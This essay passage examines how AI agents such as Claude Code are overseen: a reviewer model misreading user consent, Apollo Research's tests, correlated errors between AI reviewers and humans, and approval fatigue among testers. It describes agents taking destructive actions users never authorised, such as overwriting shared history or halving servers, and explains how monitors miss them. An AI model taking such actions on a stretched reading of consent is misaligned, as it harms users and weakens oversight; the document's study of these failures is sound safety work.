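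In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this to cover overwriting the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once and the reviewer treated that as permission for the next one, as the shop's agent did with the manager's yes about the backups. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

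Giving the reviewer more facts about its surroundings seems to have worked better. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with artificial dangerous actions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these cases to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

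A reviewer can also adopt the agent's misreading when one agent gives work to another. The second agent treats the first agent's instruction as the user's message, so a reviewer that examined only the second agent's work would find everything authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction when the first agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with the user's own words. In the shop, a review at that point could catch the change from "cut the bill" to "halve the checkout servers".

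### When reviewers share mistakes

A reviewer that reads the user's words for itself may still misread them in the same way as the agent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that such correlated errors could make a large body of AI research misleading, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They write about plans to have AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe, but the same argument applies to much smaller jobs that one model does and another checks.

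They give several reasons to expect the errors in AI work to be harder to find than those in human work:

- Developers train models to produce work that people approve of. The errors that survive this training are therefore the ones that people are least likely to notice.
- Models make mistakes that people wouldn't make, so human reviewers don't think to look for them.
- Copies of a model share everything they learned, and different models may share training data and methods.
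- Agents produce so much work that people have to review it quickly.
- Some future work may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

The third reason applies most directly to using a second model as a reviewer. Suppose ten reviews all rely on the same assumption about what the operator meant, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong. All ten will then pass a bad plan at least 5% of the time, and a hundred more reviews based on the same assumption won't lower that rate.

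Bowkis and colleagues point out that these connections can be hard to find. Several pieces of evidence can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them appear related, and a new discovery can undermine many of them at once. In most fields, people find such errors through later experiments and practical failures. Bowkis and colleagues fear that this won't work for very capable AI, because the first practical failure could be catastrophic.

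Bowkis and colleagues argue this but don't measure how strongly real reviewers' errors are correlated. They propose experiments that could help, such as giving non-experts work that an expert can grade reliably and counting how many errors the non-experts find with different review methods.

### The person who answers

The user is the obvious independent reviewer because she knows what she meant, but she has to read each request properly. Claude Code users approved 93% of the requests they received, according to the first of Anthropic's two accounts, and 97% according to the second. By themselves, these rates are weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are for safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve.

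Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall over a session.

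This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. It is weaker evidence about how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, which it published to explain why auto mode would become the default for most of its individual and team plans.

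The results also show how often the testers and auto mode made the same mistakes. Anthropic gives the number of commands that only the testers caught and the number that only auto mode caught. The numbers that both caught and both missed can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

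The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Having a tester check everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both people and the model. If the study used few different commands, one or two like that could account for most of the gap between 6 and 16.

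Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret, because users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It had earlier called auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reads every request.

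Yudkowsky warned on Arbital that users may stop checking an AI that is nearly always right, which he called the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency". They may skip the check when the AI is right 99% of the time, although skipping it would be safe only at something like 99.999999%. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would average ten errors a day at the first rate and one about every 270 years at the second.

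A more accurate agent can therefore bring little improvement. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its actions wrong and an alert operator catches 90% of those errors, so 1% of all its actions are uncaught errors. A new version gets only 1% wrong, but the operator has relaxed and catches only 5% of the errors, so 0.95% of all its actions are uncaught errors.

The theories of asking for help also depend on human attention, since a guarantee that an agent will do nearly as well as its mentor means little if the mentor has stopped paying attention. But the mentors in these theories choose actions themselves, whereas Claude Code's users approve actions the agent has chosen. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if she would never have stumbled into it on her own.

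People seem to pay more attention to some requests for approval than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single action. A plan may offer more to disagree with, but it also comes before the work and shows what the work is for. The shop's manager would have a better chance of stopping the move to slower storage if she saw the whole plan rather than fourteen requests to delete old backups.

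An operator could also test herself the way the experiment tested its participants, by having a program occasionally insert a dangerous request that does nothing if she approves it. If she approves one, she knows she has stopped reading. But these tests only measure whether she notices commands that look dangerous, and a request to halve some servers and restore them later looks safe. She would be more likely to notice the problem if the request also listed every customer page that depends on those servers, taken from the cloud provider's records instead of the agent's summary.
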